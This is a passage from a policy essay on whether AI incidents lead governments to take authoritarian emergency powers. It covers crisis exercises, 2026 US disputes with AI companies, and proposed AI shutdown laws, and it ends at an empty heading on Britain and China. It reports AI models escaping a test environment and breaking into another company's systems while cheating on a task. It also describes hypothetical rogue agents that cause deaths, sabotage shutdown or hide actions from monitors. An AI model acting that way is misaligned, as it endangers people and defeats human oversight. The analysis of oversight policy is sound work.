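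Organisers could test for abuse without much difficulty. They could secretly tell the player acting as president to use the crisis to win the next election. They could add a judge, a journalist and an opposition leader, and record whether each measure had an end date and whom it affected. They could also run the exercise many times and require a randomly chosen half of the groups to share evidence with the opposition, which would show whether access to evidence changed the outcome. Players still wouldn't behave exactly like politicians, but the exercise would at least measure abuse.

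### Warning shots that change nothing

All of these exercises begin with a crisis that the government has noticed. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that people hoping for a political turning point can rely on getting one.

The event might never come, or might come too late. Near-misses rarely make national headlines, and job losses can build up too gradually to shock anyone. Better safeguards might also stop amateurs but not a determined group, so the first serious harm could be very large and come without smaller warnings. Leicht thinks policymakers would then struggle to find the right balance "between Bostromian crackdowns and reckless abandon".

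People might also not realize that AI played a part in the event. A cyberattack carried out with AI can look like the work of unusually good human hackers, and the power cuts happen long before a technical report explains the attack. In that case, politicians will probably regulate the security of power companies but not AI models.

The event might instead draw attention to the wrong issue. Leicht's example is a deepfake (a convincing fake video or recording) that causes a stock market panic or disrupts an election. The first big scare may fix political positions for years, so later, more important events could have less effect. A deepfake scare also seems more dangerous for free speech than a laboratory accident, because the obvious remedy is to control what people publish.

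Some researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence have drawn up a longer list of conditions for a warning shot to work. They argue that it must happen early enough to matter and be sudden, shocking and hard to explain away. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a workable policy must be ready. The researchers applied these conditions to several kinds of event and concluded that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

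| Event | Why it might not lead to limits on AI | What a government might still seek |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic caused with AI's help | Its origin is hard to establish, and AI may help to find a vaccine | Travel bans, health surveillance |
| A dramatic military use of AI | Armed forces want the same advantage | Secrecy, faster military deployment |
| A cyberattack on infrastructure | People blame the attacker and want AI for defence | Monitoring of networks, action against suspected groups |

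This pessimism about warning shots is little comfort for anyone worried about authoritarian responses, as the powers in the last column show. The researchers count a warning shot as a failure if it doesn't restrain AI development, but a leader who wants emergency powers doesn't need the public to understand AI, or even to know that AI was involved.

The break-in at Hugging Face partly contradicts Leicht's argument, since it drew attention to the shutdown bill even though it killed nobody. The break-ins by Anthropic's models, which went unnoticed for months, fit the argument better. Since an incident can either draw attention or go unnoticed, Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, who hope that a crisis would make international cooperation possible, can't count on governments recognising one.

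### One incident, two outcomes

This invented example starts with an incident much like RAND's. An AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and disrupts vehicles and water pumps in a large city, and 26 people die. The president would like more power but has no plan for a coup. An existing law allows 30 days of emergency measures, after which the legislature must vote on any extension. The president's party has a narrow majority, and a few of its members sometimes vote against the government.

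The two versions differ only in who receives the company's records and what is announced on the third day. In version A, the company has to send its records to an independent evaluator and a legislative committee that includes opposition members. The evaluator announces that the AI agent escaped and that no one ordered the attack. In version B, the records go only to the president's office, which classifies them, and a spokesman says that members of a protest movement directed the agent.

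| Step | Version A: the agent escaped, and outsiders can check | Version B: the government blames protesters, and outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise an AI failure | Yes, as a loss of control | Yes, but as misuse |
| It becomes a political crisis | The public is angry with the company and its regulator | The public fears that the protesters will attack again |
| The government takes exceptional powers | It shuts down the model and inspects data centers | It arrests activists, bans demonstrations and monitors people who run AI models |
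| The powers outlast the threat or hit opponents | The evaluator finds no remaining copies, and the legislature lets the powers lapse | Legislators can't tell whether the threat has passed, so they extend the powers, with the movement's leaders still in jail |

In version A, the sequence stops at the last step, and the result is perhaps an ordinary law on inspections. In version B, the sequence is completed, although the incident is no worse. The choice of culprit mainly determines whom the emergency measures affect, and access to the records determines whether anyone can show that the measures are unnecessary.

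If the government blames protesters but outsiders can see the records, the accusation may collapse within days, as the Spanish government's account of the Madrid bombings did in 2004. If it correctly blames the company but keeps the records secret, the result could resemble the committee in *AI 2027*. Nobody would be in jail, but outsiders couldn't judge whether the government still needed its control over the company.

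A government might find version B hard to sustain, because the city's transport and water companies would have their own records. Those records would be of limited help, though. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell from its own records whose model had broken in. An employee of the AI company who knew the truth might be the best hope of exposing it, which is a practical reason to protect whistleblowers before an incident happens.

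The example also depends on the few legislators willing to vote against their own president. If the majority were as loyal as Orbán's was in Hungary, the legislature in version A could read the evaluator's report and extend the emergency anyway.

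## How governments reacted to AI incidents in 2026

Scenario writers and exercise designers have to guess how officials will behave in an AI crisis, but their guesses can be compared with some of what the US government did in 2026. The government put heavy pressure on one AI company in February and again in June, although neither case followed a harmful AI failure. It did much less after AI models broke into another company's systems in July.

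| | Pentagon dispute | Commerce Department block | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | February | June | July |
| Trigger | Anthropic's limits on military use | A reported way around a model's safeguards | OpenAI models left a test environment |
| Known harm | None | None | A break-in, with no deaths |
| Government's response | Excluded Anthropic from defence work | Required a licence for any foreign user | Bills, then a voluntary accord |
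| Latest state | One court against the government, one for it | Ended after 18 days | No new federal law by early December |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a policy written for government users. Six months later, it insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court filing in which Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company could dictate its operational decisions.

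In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to accept unrestricted military use of its AI model, Claude, or lose its contract. The Associated Press reported that defence officials also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to work for national defence. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a hazard and the second that it was indispensable. The day before the deadline, the Pentagon seemed to drop its threat to invoke the Act but keep its threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

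Anthropic did not give way, and on 4 March Hegseth sent it two notices, under two procurement laws, designating it a supply-chain risk. Defence contractors could no longer use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation and ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports Lin's finding that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it and had no articulable basis to expect sabotage.

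On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why. The majority said that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block tasks the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that openly enforcing a restriction is not the kind of risk the law covers.

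On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

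According to Anthropic's petition, the majority in the September ruling called the Pentagon's procedural shortcuts harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Applied to emergencies in general, that reasoning weakens the right to a hearing more the more determined an official is. A defender of the ruling could reply that the two sides had negotiated for months, so the Pentagon already knew what Anthropic would say.

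No safety failure prompted the dispute, so a theory in which a crisis enables coercion can't explain it. The dispute is a useful baseline for future incidents. If the government pressures an AI company after one, observers will have to ask whether the pressure is any greater than it was in February.

### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on assessing advanced models before release. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers who joined would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The period was 90 days in a draft that Trump abandoned in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The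 National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

The order states that its section on model releases does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But a company can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about its two most capable models. Mythos 5 had exceptional hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was a version for the public with extra safeguards. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone.

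The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards that would give users abilities like those of Mythos. The warning came from Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that the method the company had seen demonstrated found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process set out in statute. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the government did not publish the letter or its evidence.

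The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found the use of these powers unusual in several ways:

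- The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the administration had declined to enforce, covered only model weights, the numbers that a model consists of.
- The letter treated remote use of a model as an export. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of remote access to software, and a bill then before Congress would have given it the authority it seemed to assume it already had.
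- A power tied to particular countries became a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown also thought the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has fairly regularly used private letters like this one to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but finds no precedent for one this broad. It also reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute.

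On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called testing a reasonable idea but objected to "the government picking the customers".

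The block was much like the hypothetical 14-day shutdown order in that it lasted about as long and was aimed, at least officially, at a hazard. But it ended when the department chose, rather than on a fixed date or after a judge's review. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the letter, but the department lifted the block within weeks, before the case could offer much protection.

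At a House hearing in July, members of both parties questioned the process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said the letter had not needed review by other agencies and was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained about major policies being made through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

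Another member asked what would happen if the next company did not come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the June order. The block had ended, but the threat of another made the voluntary framework somewhat less voluntary. The government therefore kept slightly more power over AI companies than it had before the block, without a vote or a declaration of emergency.

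### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. People disagreed about what kind of failure this was. OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on their assigned task and did not aim to harm anyone.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes three interpretations of the incident. Enthusiasts took it as proof of how good the models were, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI's team. People worried about extinction agreed that the models were capable but saw the incident as a warning, and the campaign group ControlAI renewed its call for an international ban on superintelligence. Security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI, which had lowered the models' guardrails for the test, and one called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties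 turned off".

Politicians in Washington showed less interest in how the incident had happened. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the shutdown bill on 23 July, and Lieu argued that the country needs it to prevent "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Several AI safety groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported it immediately, according to Eastern Eye's *US lawmakers want the power to pull the plug*. This gave the bill the organised support that Birkland considers important after a focusing event.

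The bill did not fit the incident well. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others, but the break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. As with the Iraq War, though in a much milder form, a crisis helped an existing proposal that addressed a related but different danger.

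Klonick argues that a shutdown power is the wrong remedy because it is meant for a machine too powerful to contain. Describing the machine that way also suits OpenAI, because the mistake then advertises the product's power. If a company ran a careless test, the remedies are compulsory incident reports, outside audits of its test procedures and liability for harm to others. Klonick somewhat overstates the contrast, because the bill also requires incident reports, and a careless company may still need an order to stop. Klonick also doesn't draw out what the argument means for civil liberties. The idea of an unstoppable machine helps justify giving an official the power to act alone, whereas auditing and suing careless companies spreads power out.

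### The September argument

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI to improve more slowly. According to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the July attack could take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, agreed that development should slow. Altman asked for the government's help mainly with international coordination.

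Trump replied two days later that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, which the country already had. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he also wrote in the same post that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and told traitors and leakers to beware. In other posts, quoted by MeriTalk, he called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX". He also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things.

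Vice President JD Vance found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and suspected a Trojan horse. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the executives to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks was right that no law prevented a company from pausing, but a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. A fear of lawsuits also suggests that the danger is real.

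House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, did not want Congress to take the lead. He warned that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the US lose the race with China. *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wanted Trump to summon everyone to the White House, "go in a big room, close the door, and sort this out". Posner and Vermeule describe emergencies in which the executive acts and Congress acquiesces, but Johnson was offering to acquiesce before the executive had decided to do anything.

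Democrats in Congress asked for ordinary legislative measures. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called for decisive action and said his party would take up the shutdown bill at its next meeting. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, requested a classified briefing on how the administration oversaw model testing and how the country would defend itself against AI cyberattacks. Senator Jacky Rosen asked for an immediate hearing with the heads of the AI companies.

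In securitization theory, the government is usually the one that declares a threat. In September the companies presented their own product as a threat, and the president refused to accept that it was one. He did use the language of threat, but about China and his critics. This may be more worrying for civil liberties than a government that fears an AI model and wants to control it, because a government that sees a conspiracy of leakers has a reason to go after people, including company employees who could reveal that an official account of an incident was false. The post announced no prosecutions.

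### From the accord to December

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for that company, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the four measures on its single page:

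- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed

The accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standard they apply. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution. Unlike a constitution, which normally limits the government, the accord places no limits on Trump. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, and said he would name somebody to oversee the agreement.

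The text allows that turning the measures into law over time might make sense. Trump was less open to the idea earlier that day. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he promised never to stifle AI and later told reporters that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation.

Congress produced several AI bills but passed none. In mid-September, Republican senator John Kennedy was preparing an AI kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Kennedy tried to pass his bill quickly, fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. The House then left for a seven-week break before the midterm elections, according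 to *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026). Lieu's separate House bill was still waiting in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

The elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January, but the law has not changed yet. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Their planned investigations include how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. But some future committee chairs lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

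House members of both parties also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, members are to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. The caucus could give legislators an account of the next incident that doesn't come only from the White House or the company. But an informal caucus, unlike a committee, can't compel evidence, so its usefulness will depend on whether people answer its questions voluntarily.

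According to AP, legislators still had no clear consensus by 4 December. They disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state rules and whether the Senate needed a new committee. The leading proposals included safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. The White House had published its own legislative framework in March. By AP's description, it covered children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so it offered little help with a model that escapes its operators' control.

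### Coercion before the failure, restraint after it

The July incident completed the first of the four steps from an AI failure to an authoritarian response, because people recognised that an AI had failed. It perhaps completed part of the second, because some people thought the failure was an urgent threat, but the politicians who controlled the White House and Congress did not. Nobody took emergency powers. The main results were bills, an argument about whether the danger existed, and a promise by the companies to check themselves.

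The administration did not use the July incident to restrict the public or shut down OpenAI's models, even though many Americans were worried by September and it had shown in June that it could withdraw a model from public use with one letter. This counts against a strong version of Kemp's stomp reflex. Tushnet's explanation fits these events better. Officials who wanted fast AI development before July still wanted it afterwards, and the incident gave them no reason to use powers they did not want to use.

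It is still odd that the government acted most forcefully when no AI system had failed. Favouritism could explain this, because Anthropic had criticised the government and was the target both times. There may also be more innocent reasons. Commerce had an export law it could use against a danger that involved foreigners, whereas the July attack was over by the time OpenAI explained the break-in, so there was little left to switch off. The government also put pressure on OpenAI by asking it to hold back GPT-5.6, though this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received. Three episodes are too few to choose between these explanations.

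None of this required a state of emergency. A president who denies the danger and says his own judgement is the safeguard can claim wide discretion without declaring one. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told MeriTalk that the White House was relying on "secret, arbitrary processes and vague threats of retaliation". The record partly supports this. The Commerce letter was secret, and a judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated. But the letter lasted 18 days, another court sided with the Pentagon, and both measures targeted a company that could afford to sue. They are evidence that legal limits on the executive's dealings with AI companies are weak, which falls short of authoritarian rule.

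The lack of an authoritarian response to the July 2026 incident is only weak evidence about whether AI failures lead to such responses. Suppose one person thought an incident like this had a 2% chance of producing one, and another thought the chance was 20%. The first gave a 98% chance to what happened, and the second gave it 80%. Someone who started out evenly divided between the two views should now favour the first with a probability of 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80), or about 55%. Three independent incidents without such a response would raise that only to about 65%.

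The circumstances were also unusually mild. Nobody died, the company responsible came forward within days, and the victim thanked it. If the models had broken into a hospital and delayed operations, patients would have sued, the story would have stayed in the news for weeks, and officials might have named a culprit before anyone knew the cause. The president at the time also saw AI as a valuable source of national wealth. A government that already wanted to monitor people who run AI models could have responded quite differently to the same five days of uncertainty.

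## Emergency powers that governments have or want over AI

The US government used no emergency powers after the July break-in, so it is unclear what it could have done. Congress has never passed a law for AI emergencies, so officials would have to choose among laws about war production, foreign threats and natural disasters. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that President Trump thinks existing laws are enough, but that experts warned nobody has tested the older laws on the most advanced models.

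### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February, dates from the Korean War. It originally gave the government seven kinds of authority. In 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts, Congress let four of them expire: requisitioning property, setting prices and wages, settling labour disputes, and controlling consumer and property loans. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain:

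- **Title I** lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fulfil them before other orders.
- **Title III** pays companies to expand production, through loans, purchases and subsidies.
- **Title VII** contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including one to set up voluntary agreements with industry.

Title I is much more useful for obtaining something quickly than for stopping something. A president could use it to order a cloud company to give computing capacity to a government team hunting for copies of an escaped model, ahead of the company's other customers. But Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* explains that the government has to pay for what it orders, and that the law does not typically let it seize a company or dictate every aspect of a product's design. A creative lawyer might argue that the president can force a company to switch off its model by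 redirecting enough computing power to government work. That would use a law meant to increase production to shut down a model, and the company would probably sue.

Title VII also lets the government demand information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used this power in an executive order that made AI developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Making a similar demand might be the best use of the DPA in an AI emergency, because the developer would have most of the facts.

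Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, and it lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap law extended the government's defence production authorities and federal funding until 11 December, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The DPA was therefore still in force on 5 December. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that negotiators will probably extend the stopgap into March, which would presumably keep the DPA in force too. The House has also voted, by 216 to 212, for a defence bill that would renew the act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

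Even if the DPA lapsed, a few of its provisions would remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One is the power to set up voluntary agreements, which Trump invoked in June 2026 to bring weapons makers together over munitions shortages (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). Companies that join such an agreement get some protection from antitrust law, so AI developers might use one to coordinate their response to a rogue model.

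The DPA's history partly fits Higgs's ratchet. Four of its original authorities ended as the Korean War was ending, but presidents have since used the rest for purposes far from war. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. Biden used it for clean energy, and Trump used it for natural gas in April 2026.

A bill to revise the DPA, which a House committee approved 41 to 0, would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also limit control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, plus 180 days if the president reports to Congress that the extension is essential. But the first limit could have a bad side effect, because a president who can now use Title I without a declaration would have to declare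 an emergency first, which would make many other powers available.

### Declaring a national emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president alone can declare an emergency and has to name the laws he will use. The declaration lasts a year, and he can renew it every year without a vote in Congress. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019, both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

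The declaration's only effect is to let the president use well over a hundred powers in other statutes. Of these statutes, presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* (2026) explains that IEEPA lets the president regulate many kinds of international transaction.

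On 26 August 2026, Trump used both laws to declare a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage electricity grid (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). According to the order's text (Federal Register, 2026), the growth of data centers and AI has helped make the country more dependent on reliable electricity, so an attack on the grid would do more harm. The order treats AI as something that needs protection and foreign equipment as the danger.

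The executive order on the U.S. power grid shows how much power an emergency declaration can give the government before any disaster happens. The Energy Department can block or undo purchases of equipment linked to certain foreign entities. Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) notes that it may be able to do this before it finishes writing the rules. The department can also make owners disconnect or remove installed equipment, according to The Tribune's *Trump signs executive order banning foreign equipment from US grid*. However, it has to consider whether the electricity supply will stay reliable and whether replacements are available. A president could write a similar order about foreign AI models and make American companies delete the copies they use.

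IEEPA would be harder to use against an American model that escaped from an American company, because the law requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Officials would need a foreign connection, such as copies of the model on servers abroad. This requirement gives officials a reason to look for a foreign culprit, which could be dangerous, since suspicion of China led participants in RAND's exercise to consider war.

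Courts have set some limits on IEEPA. The law does not let the president regulate personal communications or "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on these exceptions to block Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A company whose model mainly writes text could make a similar argument, though it would be weaker for a model that operates machinery. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA's power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling suggests that judges won't read vague emergency language as permission for everything, but importers had already been paying the tariffs for about a year.

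The Communications Act of 1934 could affect ordinary people much more directly. The Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far this wording covers the internet. A president who mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese attack might try to use the power on the internet anyway. A broad order would cut off journalists and protesters as well as the AI.

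A governor could act under state disaster laws instead. These laws often grant the broadest emergency powers, since they can cover any man-made disaster and allow limits on movement. But a governor's orders generally apply only within the state. If a rogue model were running in data centers in five states, a governor would find it much easier to restrict a city's residents than to stop the model.

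### The AI Kill Switch Act

The shutdown bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in July would create a power aimed at AI systems themselves. Its text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, covers systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million. It applies only to a company that offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that one of these things had happened outside structured testing:

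- The system sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

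Only the second trigger requires that anyone be harmed. The fourth is so broad that it would arguably cover a customer-service model that started giving unjustified refunds to win good reviews. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. According to Anadolu Agency, officials could start by limiting access or disabling one capability, and the company would carry out the order because the government would have no switch of its own. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records and, where practicable, tell users about the order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

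Even the larger fine might not deter the biggest companies. A hypothetical company that takes in $30 billion a year from a model, or about $82 million a day, would lose less by keeping the model running during an emergency and paying $20 million a day than by switching it off. The bill partly addresses this by letting the attorney general ask a court to order the company to comply.

The bill gives companies some protection against shutdown orders. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

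Officials could abuse the power in several ways:

- **Individual users.** The secretary could order a company to suspend an account that officials think poses a risk of a covered incident, or of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The order would have to be proportionate, but an official could use a real incident to cut off people who had little to do with it. The bill gives only the company a right to appeal.
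- **Time.** Orders have no end date. The secretary has to report each one to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and Congress doesn't vote on the order.
- **Scope.** The secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. This could keep the law up to date, but it could also extend the power without new legislation.
- **Secrecy.** Public-records laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, so outsiders might struggle to check whether an incident justified an order.

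A one-page amendment could fix most of these problems. For instance, it could limit account suspensions to users directly involved in the incident, let those users appeal, and end every order after 14 days unless a judge extended it.

*OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* (Asianet Newsable) lists the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI among the bill's backers. The alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called the bill a common-sense safeguard that both parties should support, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Moran argued that AI should keep advancing while humans keep the ability to control it.

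Adam Thierer thinks the government is much more likely to misuse a mandated shutdown power than to stop an attack in time. He told Reason that such a power over communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if abused, and that it raises free-speech concerns. According to Reason, legislators gave up a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because of similar fears. Thierer also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety, and he notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems.

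Thierer's doubt about speed is reasonable, since the July attack was over before OpenAI explained it. But a model that kept spreading for weeks would leave time for an order. His objection about Chinese systems is weaker, because the government would still need to stop an American model that was causing harm. His strongest objection is the fear of misuse, because the bill covers user accounts.

Reason also raised the concern that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the bill's sponsors had a draft before the break-in became public. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objected that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he wanted policymakers to focus on compulsory monitoring instead.

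Senator John Kennedy's rival bill would require a switch but leave the decision to use it with the company. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul blocked it because an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software. Kennedy's design would make political abuse of the switch harder, but a company that stood to lose millions of dollars an hour might wait too long to use it. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct a federal agency to write standards for tracking AI agents and verifying who built and operates them. Those standards could help investigators identify a culprit quickly, but a government could also use a record of who runs every agent to find its opponents.

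Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California's proposal

On 16 November 2026, California's government published a report recommending a shutdown power with some safeguards that the federal bill lacks. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, pending judicial review, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

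Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and they would have to withdraw a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order. The report is not binding, and the state has no such power unless its legislature creates it.

California's trigger depends on a prediction, whereas the federal bill's emergency power requires a determination that an incident has already occurred. Acting earlier could save lives, but a prediction is harder to check than a count of deaths. The report partly addresses this by proposing that licensed independent organisations test models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials would then have evidence from outside the company, and a judge could compare it with the officials' account.

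Reporting deadlines matter too, because officials can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about. California already requires developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the federal bill would allow 15 days. In 15 days, a rogue model could spread widely and officials could promote a false explanation.

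### Britain and China

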